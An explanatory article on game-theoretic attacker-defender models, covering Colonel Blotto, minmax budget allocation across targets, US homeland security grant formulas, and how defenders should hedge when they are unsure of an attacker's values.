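# Game-theoretic models of defending many targets against a strategic attacker

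## The problem: many targets, a limited budget and an attacker who chooses

Researchers use game-theoretic models of defense to study how a defender with limited means should protect many targets when an attacker can study the defenses before choosing where to strike. The defender may be a government guarding ports and power stations, an army guarding missile sites, or a company guarding a computer network. Mathematicians and military analysts built the first of these models in the twentieth century, and many economists, political scientists and engineers took them up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *A Review of Attacker-Defender Games and Cyber Security*, Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2024) treat this work as the foundation for the more recent use of game theory in computer security. The attacker in that field can now be an AI system running many copies of itself at once, a case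 the early models were not designed for.

### Random hazards and strategic attackers

A burglar, unlike a storm, can respond to an owner's defenses. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An owner has two warehouses, A with $100,000 of goods and B with $90,000. If a storm or burglar hits an unprotected warehouse, the owner loses everything inside. The owner can afford either one heavy shutter, which cuts the chance of that loss from 100 percent to 20 percent at one warehouse, or two light shutters, which cut it to 60 percent at both. In one case, a storm will hit a single warehouse, with a 60 percent chance of hitting A and a 40 percent chance of hitting B. In the other, a burglar will look at both buildings and choose the one with the larger expected haul.

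| Protection | Expected loss from the storm | Burglar goes to | Expected loss from the burglar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $96,000 | A | $100,000 |
| Heavy shutter on A | $48,000 | B | $90,000 |
| Heavy shutter on B | $67,200 | A | $100,000 |
| Light shutters on both | $57,600 | A | $60,000 |

The best defense against the storm is the heavy shutter on A, the likelier target, where it halves the expected loss. The odds stay at 60 to 40 whatever the owner does, so protecting A doesn't make the storm more likely to hit B. The burglar, however, will see the shutter on A and choose B instead, so the shutter reduces the owner's loss by only $10,000, compared with an expected $48,000 against the storm. The pair of light shutters, which was second best against the storm, is the best defense against the burglar.

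*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves a general version of this comparison, in which each unit of spending at a site reduces the damage there by a constant amount. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site if the attacker is strategic. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion to some measure of size or risk.

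The distinction also undercuts a standard engineering test. Reliability analysts often call a power grid robust if it survives the loss of any single component, or if the combinations of failures that would bring it down are improbable enough. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, object that such a system may still not survive an intelligent attack. Three critical substations are unlikely to fail on the same night by accident, but an attacker who knows they are critical can target all three at once. One of the four settings in Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, combines strategic and nonstrategic threats, as when a public health system has to prepare for both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks of new diseases.

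### The basic terms

A target is anything an attacker may strike and a defender may protect, whether or not it is a place. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, points out that the two targets in a model can be either two cities or nuclear and biological attacks on the same city.

Each target has a value to each side. In Bier's notation, the attacker gains *a*ᵢ from a successful attack on target *i*, and the defender loses *d*ᵢ. If the two are equal at every target, the game is zero-sum. The burglary above is zero-sum because the burglar takes what the owner loses. Bier thinks equal values are unrealistic for terrorism, where a famous monument may attract an attacker far more than the economic damage or loss of life would suggest. In a nonzero-sum game, a defense can increase the defender's loss. Suppose warehouse B also holds business records that are worthless to the burglar but bring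 the owner's loss there to $150,000. With the heavy shutter on A, the burglar attacks B instead, and the owner's loss rises from $100,000 to $150,000. This shift of an attack from a hardened target to another is called deflection.

The success probability *p*ᵢ is the chance that an attack on target *i* succeeds, given what the defender has spent there. On average, the attacker therefore gains *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ from attacking target *i*, and the defender loses *d*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. Hardening is spending that lowers the success probability at one target. The budget is the total the defender can spend across all targets, which in the illustration is the price of one heavy shutter. Some models have no fixed budget, and the defender minimizes expected losses plus spending.

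Most models assume diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar spent on a target lowers the probability of a successful attack by less than the dollar before it. The graph of probability against spending is therefore convex, a falling curve that flattens out. *A Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) uses the form *p* = *A*e^(−β*c*), where *c* is spending on the target, *A* is the probability with no spending, and β measures how quickly spending lowers it. If *A* is 1 and each million dollars halves the probability, the first million lowers it by 50 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 12.5. The probability never reaches zero, and Bier likewise assumes that no finite sum buys perfect protection.

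Diminishing returns are a reason to spread money across targets even when the threat is random. In the illustration, each light shutter cost half as much as the heavy one and lowered the probability half as much. If each had cut the probability to 45 percent, the pair would have been the better choice against the storm too, with an expected loss of about $43,000. So a spread-out defense doesn't by itself show that the planner considered a strategic attacker.

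A best response is the action that serves one side best given what the other side does. An attacker who sees the defenses does best by striking the target where *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ is largest, so the burglar facing a shutter on A prefers B. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each side, such that neither side gains by changing its plan alone. An owner who knows how the burglar will respond to each arrangement fits the two light shutters. The burglar then goes to A, where the expected haul is $60,000, compared with $54,000 at B, and neither side can improve on that.

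That reasoning applies to a sequential game, in which the attacker sees the defender's allocation before choosing a target. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. In a simultaneous game, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, as when a guard picks a building to patrol on the night that a burglar picks one to rob. The two sides need not move at the same moment. A game in which the second player cannot see the first player's move is equivalent to a simultaneous one, a standard result that *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* applies to data leaks. If the warehouse owner and the burglar choose simultaneously, no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the burglar were certain to go to A, the owner would put the heavy shutter there, the burglar would then prefer B, the owner would want the shutter on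 B, and so on. Each side therefore has to choose partly at random.

### Where the models came from

The French mathematician Émile Borel described a game of this kind in 1921. As Sobolev (1970) restates it in *On a game of Borel*, two players each divide one unit of force among three places without seeing the other's division. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Borel with solving the case of equal forces and three equally valued battlefields several years before John von Neumann proved the central theorem on zero-sum games. An English translation of Borel's paper came out only in 1953, according to the HET Website's *Émile Borel, 1871-1956*. By then the game had taken the name Colonel Blotto from a 1950 memorandum that Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner wrote for the US Air Force.

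The practical problem came from the Cold War. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949), in *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, looked for the best attack and the best defense when each side knows the other's strength but not its plan. Dresher later wrote a textbook from RAND's work on the subject, *Games of Strategy* (1961). These early models mostly added up the value of the targets held or lost. *Systems Defense Games*, a 1970s working paper by Shubik and Weber, dropped that simplification because a telephone or early-warning network can reroute messages around a few dead nodes but fail completely once the number of dead nodes passes a critical point. The published version (Shubik and Weber, 1981) also compares the cost of defending such a system with the cost of hardening its targets.

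After September 2001 the attacker in the models became a terrorist group, and the defender a government with a new security budget. In *Terrorism and game theory*, Sandler and Arce (2003) already noted many articles applying game theory to terrorism. The US government's spending also gave researchers a real allocation to dispute. Bier reports that Congress guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the federal grants for terrorism preparedness, so about 40 percent of the money was split equally among the states regardless of size, risk or need. Critics complained that Wyoming received more per head than New York. Some states copied the method. California, for example, gave each county a base amount of $5,000. A separate program for high-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year, and several of the 80 had fewer than half a million people.

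The formula was defended on political grounds. The economist Benjamin Zycher called subsidies that buy the votes needed to pass more urgent spending "efficient pork". Bier cites the reply that 0.75 percent per state exceeded most minimums in other federal grant programs, which makes it hard to see the whole sum as needed to win a majority. The balance did shift towards urban areas. Cromwell and Drozd calculated that 66 percent of the money for fiscal year 2007 went to specific urban areas, although 31 percent still went to the states in equal parts.

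Against a strategic attacker, the policy that Golany and colleagues derive spreads money by sending it to whichever site would suffer most. Equal shares also spread money, but a flat payment to each state ignores what is there to attack. Cromwell and Drozd's own proposal is to equalize the marginal expected loss across targets. Its basic form is limited because it assumes that protecting one target does not raise the risk at any other, which is true of storms. They add terrorists' reactions only afterwards, as a complication.

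Any better rule requires a list of the targets, and the government also had trouble compiling one. *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), examined the inventory that DHS was building to support decisions about protection. The inventory grew from 160 sites in summer 2003 to 77,069 entries by January 2006, including a petting zoo, a bean festival and the Mule Day Parade. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state and about 50 percent more than New York. The database marked 11,018 entries as nationally significant and 32,631 as not significant, and left the rest undetermined.

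The department answered that critics had misread the database. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, DHS described it as an inventory from which to draw up lists of critical assets, said that it kept a separate list of about 2,200 of those, and denied that the database drove decisions on grants. That reply is fair, but even a good list, ranked by importance, would not settle how to spend the money, because the best set of things to protect on a larger budget is not always the old set plus one more. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town choosing where to garage its bomb-disposal trucks. A town with one truck would choose the most central spot, but if it had two, the best pair of spots might not include that one.

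### What the simplest models assume

*A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covers 127 journal articles from the preceding 15 years and finds that most assume a perfectly rational attacker, indifference to risk, and complete information on both sides. The basic model of defending many targets makes five more specific assumptions, and much of the research consists of dropping one of them to see what changes.

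The model allows only one attack. Bier justifies this by arguing that one attempt might use up the attacker's resources, or lead to the attacker being "detected and disabled". This assumption fits a small terrorist cell better than someone probing a computer network from abroad, who may lose nothing by failing and can try the next machine.

The attacker also sees every defense before choosing. Brown and colleagues call this assumption strong but prudent, because an attacker who knows less about the system can do no more damage than one who knows it perfectly. They cite a captured al Qaeda manual which claims that public sources yield at least 80 percent of the information needed about an enemy, and report from their own exercises that the figure is often 100 percent. Bier finds the assumption reasonable for costly construction, which is hard to hide. The assumption leaves out whatever a defender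 might gain from secrecy or bluffing.

The defender, in turn, knows what the attacker wants, and so can calculate *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ for every target and predict which one the attacker will choose. Bier drops this assumption and gives the defender only a probability distribution over the attacker's values. Even then, those values do not depend on the defenses, so the model excludes hackers who attack the most secure system for the challenge.

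The problem has a single defender who makes all the decisions and bears all the losses. In practice, states, counties, companies and householders each protect their own property, and a burglar whom one owner deters may target another instead.

Finally, Bier's basic model assumes that the attacker always strikes somewhere and chooses only the target. Bier then adds the attacker's opportunity cost, meaning what the attacker gives up by attacking, and in this extended model enough protection can deter any attack. If the burglar in the illustration could make $65,000 in some other way, the two light shutters would leave no warehouse worth robbing, and the owner's loss would fall from $60,000 to nothing. Whether real attackers can be deterred like this is disputed. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, a RAND study and President George W. Bush's National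 Security Strategy as sources of doubt that deterrence can do much against terrorists. If these doubts are justified, the opportunity cost is close to zero and the basic model is roughly right that attackers always strike somewhere. Hardening targets can then affect where they attack and whether they succeed, but will rarely prevent the attempt.

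## How to spread a budget when the attacker sees the defenses

The political scientist Robert Powell solved the basic form of this problem in 2007. In his model, a defender divides a fixed budget among several targets, and an attacker sees the result and strikes wherever the expected gain is largest. Money spent on one target has no effect on the others, though another version lets the defender also spend on border defense, which protects every target at once. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell 2009) extended the result to two sides that value the targets differently. In both the 2007 and 2009 models, the defender should choose the minmax allocation, which makes the attacker's best available payoff as small as possible.

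### Finding the minmax allocation

Suppose first that the attacker and defender agree on what each target is worth. With no defenses in place, the attacker will strike the most valuable target, so money spent defending any other achieves nothing. The defender therefore spends only on that target until attacking it is worth no more than attacking the second most valuable. Spending more on the top target alone would then be wasted, because the attacker would switch to the second. Instead, the defender divides each further dollar between the two so that they stay equally attractive to attack. Once attacking either is worth no more than attacking the third target, the defender starts protecting that one too, and so on until the money runs out.

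When the budget is spread to minimize the worst loss, every defended target offers the attacker the same expected gain, *W*. If one offered less, the defender could reduce the worst loss by moving a little money from it to the targets at *W*. Targets that offer less than *W* even when undefended get nothing, because the attacker already prefers to strike elsewhere. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) traces a similar idea, the "no-soft-spot" principle, to Dresher's 1961 textbook, which applied it to simultaneous games.

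Only one allocation minimizes the attacker's highest expected gain. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) gives a short proof for two targets. As the defender moves money from the second target to the first, the attacker's expected gain falls steadily at the first and rises steadily at the second. The two gains can therefore be equal at only one split, and the larger of them is lowest there. If they are never equal, one target is more attractive however the defender divides the money, and it should get the whole budget. The proof assumes only that more spending on a target always lowers the attack's probability of success, so it holds even without diminishing returns.

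A formula replaces the step-by-step procedure when success probability falls exponentially with spending, *p* = e^(−β*c*). If the defender protects *k* targets with a budget *C*, then

ln *W* = (Σ ln *a*ᵢ − β*C*) / *k*,

where the sum runs over the *k* defended targets, and each of them gets ln(*a*ᵢ/*W*)/β. To find out which targets belong in the sum, Shan and Zhuang start with all of them, calculate *W*, drop the least valuable target if it is worth less than *W*, and calculate again.

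### An illustration with four targets

In an invented example, four targets, A to D, are worth 100, 60, 30 and 10 to both sides. An attack succeeds with probability e^(−*c*), where *c* is the amount spent defending that target, so one unit of spending cuts the probability to 37 percent. The defender has a budget of 2 units.

Lowering A from 100 to 60 costs 0.51. Lowering both A and B from 60 to 30 costs 0.69 each, which brings total spending to 1.90. The last 0.10, divided among A, B and C, lowers all three to about 29. D is worth only 10 and would get nothing unless the budget exceeded 5.19.

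The table compares this with two simpler policies. Each cell gives the spending on a target, then the expected loss if the attacker strikes there.

| Target (value) | Minmax | In proportion to value | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (100) | 1.24; 29.0 | 1.00; 36.8 | 0.50; 60.7 |
| B (60) | 0.73; 29.0 | 0.60; 32.9 | 0.50; 36.4 |
| C (30) | 0.03; 29.0 | 0.30; 22.2 | 0.50; 18.2 |
| D (10) | 0; 10.0 | 0.10; 9.0 | 0.50; 6.1 |
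| Worst loss | 29.0 | 36.8 | 60.7 |

The even split is slightly worse than spending the whole budget on A, which would lead the attacker to choose B and cause a loss of 60. Proportional spending does better, but it spends a fifth of the budget on C and D, which the attacker would not have chosen anyway.

Proportional spending doesn't always beat an even split. With exponential returns, the minmax allocation keeps a fixed gap in spending between any two defended targets, which depends only on the ratio of their values. A gets 0.51 more than B whether the budget is 2 or 200. As the budget grows, these gaps shrink relative to the total, and the minmax allocation approaches an even split. With a budget of 20, the worst loss is 0.25 under minmax, 0.67 under an even split, and 3.7 under proportional spending, which gives A ten units of protection and D only one.

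In this example, the returns to hardening also fall quickly as more targets need it. The first 0.51 units reduce the worst loss by 40. The next 0.51 units reduce it by only 13.5, because A and B have to share them. If A had been the only target, the same units would have reduced it by 24.

Shan and Zhuang applied the same method to 47 US urban areas and the $675 million in federal security grants they received in fiscal year 2004. They valued each area by its expected property losses from terrorism, which ranged from $413 million in New York to $0.2 million in Fresno. In one run, which assumed an 80 percent chance that the attacker was strategic, only six areas got any money. New York received about $298 million, Chicago $171 million and Philadelphia, the sixth, about $0.5 million. An attack on any of the six then had an expected cost of just under $21 million. Boston got nothing because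 an attack there had an expected cost of only $18 million even without defenses. The actual grants were $47 million for New York and $7 million for Fresno, which was about 35 times Fresno's expected losses.

That comparison supports the complaint that the grants neglected the most attractive targets, but the list of six depends on an assumption about how well protection works. Shan and Zhuang assumed for illustration that each million dollars cuts an attack's remaining probability of success by about 1 percent. When they made spending five times as effective, the model's defender protected 25 areas against a strategic attacker, and when they made it a hundred times as effective, the defender protected all 47. The exercise also doesn't show that $675 million was the right total. That spending reduces the property loss from a single attack by roughly $392 million, so it can be justified only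 by lives saved or by protection that lasts for years.

### Why the defender doesn't need to randomize

Many games of the Colonel Blotto type have only complicated solutions in which both sides choose at random. Powell (2009) proves that the sequential game always has an equilibrium in pure strategies, which are plans without randomness, and that the defender chooses the same allocation in every equilibrium.

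If the attacker sees the finished defenses, randomizing can't help, because each allocation has a known worst loss and the defender can always choose the allocation with the lowest. If the attacker knows only the odds, diminishing returns still favor a fixed plan. In the illustration, when a coin toss decides whether a target gets two units of protection or none, an attack succeeds with an average probability of 57 percent. Giving the target one unit for certain costs the same on average and lowers that probability to 37 percent. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) gives a similar explanation for the frequent pure-strategy equilibria in its model, where both sides can vary their effort smoothly.

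In a zero-sum game with divisible money, it does not matter whether the attacker sees the defenses. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, solve a simultaneous version in which each unit of spending reduces damage by a constant amount. Again the defender reduces the damage at the worst targets to a common level and spends nothing on the rest. Only the attacker may need to randomize. In the four-target illustration, an attacker who moves at the same time as the defender would strike A, B and C with probability one-third each. If the attacker favored one of them, the defender would gain by moving money there.

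Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum also ask what happens when the budget grows. With one kind of resource, a larger budget never requires the defender to take anything away from a target, so a government can spend each year's money as it arrives. With two kinds, the defender may have to move resources already in place. In their example, recast here with guards and cameras, two sites face damage of 2 and 1. The defender's only guard reduces the damage at the first site to 1. The defender then receives two cameras, which work much better at the first site than at the second. The best response is to put both cameras at the first site and move the guard to the second, which leaves damage of 0.4 at each. If the guard stays at the first site, the defender can do no better than 0.68.

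### When the two sides value targets differently

Powell (2009) shows that a defender should minimize the attacker's best payoff, even when the game isn't zero-sum, rather than give extra protection to the targets the defender would most hate to lose. The attacker is then indifferent among several targets and strikes the one whose loss harms the defender least.

If the attacker strikes target *j*, the defender loses *d*ⱼ*p*ⱼ, which equals the attacker's gain *a*ⱼ*p*ⱼ multiplied by *d*ⱼ/*a*ⱼ. That ratio is fixed, so the defender can reduce the loss only by reducing the attacker's gain. But the attacker strikes *j* only if it is the best option, and no allocation can reduce the gain from the best option below *W*. The defender therefore loses at least *W* times the ratio for whichever target the attacker chooses. The minmax allocation achieves the smallest of these losses, provided that the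 attacker strikes the defended target with the lowest *d*ⱼ/*a*ⱼ.

Suppose the attacker still values the targets in the illustration at 100, 60, 30 and 10, but the defender would lose 80, 120, 90 and 10. A defender who ignored the attacker's values and leveled out these losses would spend 0.49 on A, 0.90 on B and 0.61 on C. The attacker would then strike A, and the defender's expected loss would be 49. Under the minmax allocation the attacker also strikes A, but the expected loss is only 23.

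An indifferent attacker could choose B, for a loss of 58, or C, for a loss of 87, instead of A. The defender can prevent this by moving a tiny sum from A to B and C, which makes A the attacker's clear favorite and adds almost nothing to the loss. The assumption about ties therefore gives the defender little extra advantage, and no equilibrium has the attacker choosing B or C. But the shift works only if the defender knows the attacker's values precisely. If C is worth slightly more to the attacker than the defender believes, the attacker will choose C, and the loss will be almost four times as large.

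### Threats that are partly natural

Much protective spending also guards against events that nobody plans. Powell (2007), for example, analyzes spending that protects against both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. The defender then has to balance two aims, putting money where it most reduces harm from natural events and spreading it over every target the attacker might switch to.

In the four-target illustration, with the original values and budget, suppose that an attack and an epidemic are equally likely, that an epidemic would hit C, and that the same spending protects against both. The minmax allocation gives an expected loss of 29 in either event. Spending everything on C reduces the loss from an epidemic to 4 but leaves A open to an attack with a loss of 100, for an average of 52. The best allocation is about 1.01 on A, 0.50 on B and 0.50 on C. The expected loss is then 36.5 from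 an attack and 18.3 from an epidemic, for an average of 27.4.

C now has more protection than an attacker alone would justify. A little more spending at C would reduce the loss from an epidemic by 18.3 per unit spent. The same money spent against the attacker would have to be divided between A and B, and would reduce the loss from an attack by half of 36.5 per unit, which is also 18.3. Since the two events are equally likely, the defender can't gain by moving money in either direction. Zhuang and Bier derive a similar condition for separate spending on terrorism and natural disasters. If both receive money, the last dollar spent on each must bring the same benefit. They note that Powell's result is much the same.

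A planner may not know how likely the threat is to be strategic. Shan and Zhuang compared the losses from two mistakes: treating a partly random attacker as fully strategic, and treating a partly strategic one as fully random. In their main runs, the first mistake led to smaller losses as long as the chance of a random attacker was below 73 percent. This threshold never fell below 58 percent when they varied the budget, though they acknowledge it can drop below 50 percent in extreme cases. In the epidemic illustration, it is about 74 percent. A defender who makes the first mistake still protects the most valuable targets, which the second mistake may leave undefended.

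When Shan and Zhuang assumed that a random attacker was equally likely to hit any of the 47 areas, the best allocation was the same whatever the chance that the attacker was strategic. This follows from their exponential formula, in which the benefit of another dollar at a target is proportional to the loss that remains there. Equalizing the remaining losses, the best response to a strategic attacker, therefore also equalizes the benefits. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum find a much sharper contrast between the two threats because they assume constant returns. A defender with one resource facing a random hazard can then protect each site fully or not at all, with at most one exception. The advice to concentrate against nature and spread out against an enemy therefore depends partly on how returns change as spending rises.

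### When the attacker also chooses how hard to try

Zhuang and Bier let the attacker choose a level of effort as well as a target. The probability of success rises with effort and falls with defense. They find that more defense can make the attacker try harder.

In one example, the success probability is *a*/(10(*a* + *d* + 1)), where *a* is the attacker's effort and *d* is spending on defense, so it is always below 10 percent. If success is worth 500 to the attacker and each unit of effort costs 1, the best effort against an undefended target is about 6, which gives a success probability of 8.6 percent. If the defender spends 11.5 and the attacker's effort stays the same, the probability drops to 3.3 percent. But the attacker's best response is to about double the effort, to 12.5, so the probability drops only to 5 percent. Raising defense spending above 11.5 reduces the attacker's effort,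 and at 49 the attacker gives up. For a target worth less than 40 to the attacker, more defense never increases effort.

Complete deterrence of this kind is possible only if the attacker sees the defenses first. In a simultaneous game, a defender who expected no attack would have no reason to pay for protection, and the attacker would know it.

Zhuang and Bier also find that adding a target can shift the defender's spending from terrorism to natural disasters. In one simultaneous game with a single target, the defender spends 1 unit on protecting it from terrorism and nothing on protecting it from disasters. When a second target worth 30 times as much to the attacker is added, the defender stops protecting the first target from terrorism and instead spends 0.4 on protecting it from disasters and 0.5 on protecting the second target from terrorism. From examples like this, they conclude that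 hardening becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, and that the Department of Homeland Security may have overemphasized terrorism relative to natural disasters. They exempt intelligence and border security from that criticism.

The conclusion depends on the cost of effort. If each unit of effort or spending costs the same as the last and both sides are indifferent to risk, Zhuang and Bier's model splits into a separate game for each target, and the number of targets makes no difference. Other targets matter when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, or when the attacker has a limited budget, so that effort spent on one target is unavailable for others. Zhuang and Bier think rising costs are more realistic, and they offer their results as qualitative guidance, not as a basis for specific spending decisions.

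### Where the rule breaks down

Some protection has no effect until the defender has spent a minimum amount. Suppose the only defense available in the four-target illustration is a barrier that costs 1 and cuts the attacker's probability of success to 20 percent. With a budget of 2, the defender puts barriers at A and B. This reduces the attacker's expected gain to 20 at A and 12 at B, so the attacker chooses C, which yields 30. The defended targets are no longer equally attractive, and the defender cannot adjust the spending to make them so. With a budget of 0.9, the defender cannot buy any protection.

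Randomizing the defense can also reduce the expected loss. Suppose two targets are worth 100 each and the defender can afford one barrier, which cuts the expected loss from an attack to 20. If the attacker can see the barrier, he attacks the other target and the defender loses 100. If he knows only that each target has a 50 percent chance of having the barrier, the expected loss is 60. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) studies a defender who randomizes in this way, committing to probabilities for protecting a finite number of assets before the attacker moves.

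Fewer of these results fail if returns increase over some range but have no flat stretches or jumps. The defender can still make targets equally attractive to the attacker, since that requires only that more spending always helps. But a fixed plan may no longer be best against an attacker who sees only the odds of each possible allocation. In the problem that combines attacks and epidemics, equal returns on the last dollar no longer guarantee the best allocation. Zhuang and Bier call diminishing returns crucial to their analysis and accept that returns may not diminish at low levels of spending.

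Defenders also make mistakes. Azim and Abdallah model a defender who chooses better allocations more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The more erratic the choices, the less likely the defender is to pick the minmax allocation, even though it is unique and, in their two-target exponential case, can be calculated in one line. Azim and Abdallah leave the attacker's errors for later work.

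The rule is least reliable when targets depend on one another. Suppose D, worth 10, is a contractor's office that holds the passwords to A. The minmax allocation in the table leaves D undefended, so an attacker can break in, use the passwords to get past A's defenses, and gain 110 instead of 29. The defender can correct for this only if it knows about the passwords. It would then treat the office as a target worth 110 and split the same budget among the office, A and B, making the worst loss about 45. The rule also assumes a single strike. An attacker who could hit all four original targets at once would expect to gain about 97 instead of 29.

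## When the defender does not know what the attacker wants

The minmax allocation depends on accurate knowledge of the attacker's values, which governments rarely have for terrorist groups. Bier and the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson published a model in 2007 in which the attacker knows how much it values each target, but the defender has only a probability distribution over those values.

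### Two targets and an unknown attacker

There are two targets, and as before the attacker sees the defenses and strikes where *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, value times success probability, is larger. Nothing about that choice is random, but the defender can't predict it. The defender's expected loss is therefore

*d*₁*p*₁ × P(*a*₁*p*₁ > *a*₂*p*₂) + *d*₂*p*₂ × P(*a*₂*p*₂ > *a*₁*p*₁),

where P is the defender's probability for the event in brackets. The chance of an attack on target 1 depends only on the ratio *p*₁/*p*₂, so halving both success probabilities leaves the odds between the targets unchanged. The game has a single equilibrium, and neither side randomizes in it.

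In an invented example, the targets are a museum and a station. The defender believes that the attacker's values for them are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, in which small values are common and very large ones rare. The chance that the attacker chooses the museum is *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that an attack on the museum and on the station would succeed. An attack on the station always succeeds, whatever the defender does, and the defender loses 100. The defender can protect the museum to any degree for free.

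| Success probability at the museum | Chance that the attacker chooses it | Expected loss if the museum is worth 100 | Expected loss if the museum is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100 | 60 |
| 41% | 29% | 83 | 73 |
| 10% | 9% | 92 | 91 |
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 |

If the defender values the two equally, some protection at the museum helps, but beyond a certain point adding more raises the expected loss. If the museum is perfectly safe, every attack goes to the station, and the defender is no better off than with no protection. If the museum is worth only 20 to the defender, even a little free protection there raises the expected loss. In this example, the same is true whenever the station is worth more than three times as much as the museum.

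Bier finds that any target, however important, can be "too secure", meaning that its protection is too high compared with the protection elsewhere. Making one of two targets invulnerable is a mistake unless the defender can do the same for the other. Heavy spending on a minor target therefore uses up money and also makes an attack on a major target more likely. Bier adds that occasional small or moderate attacks could indicate that a defensive strategy is working. Hausken (2014), in *Choosing what to protect when attacker resources and asset valuations are uncertain*, makes the attacker's resources uncertain as well, and also finds conditions under which the defender prefers to spend less, even though attacks on both targets are then more likely to succeed.

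A defender with a limited budget may also do best to leave one target undefended, even if an attack there is sure to succeed. Suppose now that the station can be protected, that it is worth 100 and the museum 20, and that each unit of spending cuts the success probability at either target to 37 percent of its previous level. The defender should spend everything on the station until the budget exceeds about 1.05, because money does more good there. With a budget of 2, the best split is 1.53 for the station and 0.47 for the museum. A defender who knew that the attacker valued the targets the same way would spend only 0.20 on the museum. The extra 0.27 is a hedge in case the attacker prefers the museum.

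The defender should spend more on the station if intelligence reveals that the attacker values it more than the defender thought, and less if it reveals the opposite. Comparing the average values the defender assigns to the targets can be misleading, because the defender needs to consider how likely the attacker is to prefer one target to the other. Suppose the attacker values the museum at 60 for certain, and values the station at 200 with a probability of 25 percent and at 50 otherwise. The station has the higher average value, 87.5, but if the two are equally protected, there is a 75 percent chance that the attacker will choose the museum.

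### The attacker's opportunity cost

If attacking has an opportunity cost *K*, the attacker strikes only when the highest available *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ exceeds *K*. The levels of the success probabilities then matter, not only their ratio.

The best level of spending first rises with *K* and then falls. An example with one target and known values shows why. A successful attack costs the defender 100 and is worth 100 to the attacker. Each unit of protection costs 10 and again cuts the success probability to 37 percent of its previous level. If *K* is zero, deterrence is impossible, and the defender does best to buy 2.3 units for 23. This leaves a success probability of 10 percent and an expected loss of 10, for a total cost of 33.

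If *K* is 1, the defender would have to spend 46 to lower the success probability to 1 percent and deter the attack, so it's cheaper to accept the risk and keep spending 23. If *K* is 4, a success probability of 4 percent is low enough to deter the attack, and it's worth spending about 32 to achieve that. As *K* rises further, the attacker becomes easier to deter, and spending falls to 23 when *K* is 10, 7 when *K* is 50, and zero when *K* is 100. In Bier's model, the defender doesn't know the attacker's values, so protection makes an attack less likely without ruling it out, but spending rises and falls for the same reasons.

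Bier uses this result to explain why spending on defense rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, which showed that al Qaeda's opportunity cost was lower than Americans had believed. Bier also uses it to explain why close allies, who would lose a great deal by attacking each other, spend little on defenses against each other.

The opportunity cost includes the money and people an attack uses up, the expected retaliation, the loss of foreign aid or goodwill, and the chance to attack somebody else instead. A defender can raise several of these. Bier's examples are:

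- a credible policy of retaliation, backed by military preparedness;
- diplomacy that leads other countries to impose sanctions after an attack;
- aid for those who do not attack, and peaceful dealings that benefit both sides;
- intelligence that makes it easier to stop an attack before it happens.

The model treats all of these as interchangeable amounts of *K*, which Bier admits is probably wrong in practice. A threat of retaliation, for example, does little to deter an attacker whom nobody can identify. Bier still expects such measures to do more good than hardening when there are too many valuable targets to protect.

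### Hedging among US cities

Bier, Bonorato and Wang (2013) observe in *Achieving Realistic Levels of Defensive Hedging* that officials who are unsure where terrorists will strike are likely to insist on protecting more than the few most obvious targets. In an earlier example, Bier notes that nobody would spend the whole security budget on preventing a smallpox attack, however terrible it might be, because terrorists may not have the virus or may fear infecting their own communities.

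Researchers disagree about how much the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's values should affect the allocation of defenses. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, compares two studies from 2008. Bier and several coauthors, using damage estimates for US urban areas, assumed that the attacker's values followed a Rayleigh distribution and found that widening it had little effect on the best allocation. Jenelius and colleagues assumed a Gumbel distribution and found a large effect. In Bier's study, changing the measure of a target's attractiveness could alter the allocation substantially, and this choice mattered more than the amount of uncertainty.

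The defender may also not know whether the attacker responds to defenses at all. The table shows how the best division of the $675 million in Shan and Zhuang's model changes with the chance that the attacker is strategic. The table assumes that a nonstrategic attacker is equally likely to hit New York or Chicago and never hits anywhere else.

| Urban area | Strategic: 0% | Strategic: 50% | Strategic: 80% | Actual grants, 2004 |
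|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 59% | 48% | 44% | 7% |
| Chicago | 40% | 29% | 25% | 5% |
| San Francisco | 0 | 12% | 15% | 4% |
| Washington, DC | 0 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Los Angeles | 0 | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| Philadelphia | 0 | 0 | under 1% | 3% |
| Other 41 areas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

At 80 percent, the defender already uses the minmax allocation. At 50 percent, the defender moves some money back to New York and Chicago, which lowers the expected loss from an attack there to about $16 million. The expected loss is about $25 million each for San Francisco, Washington and Los Angeles, so a strategic attacker would choose one of them.

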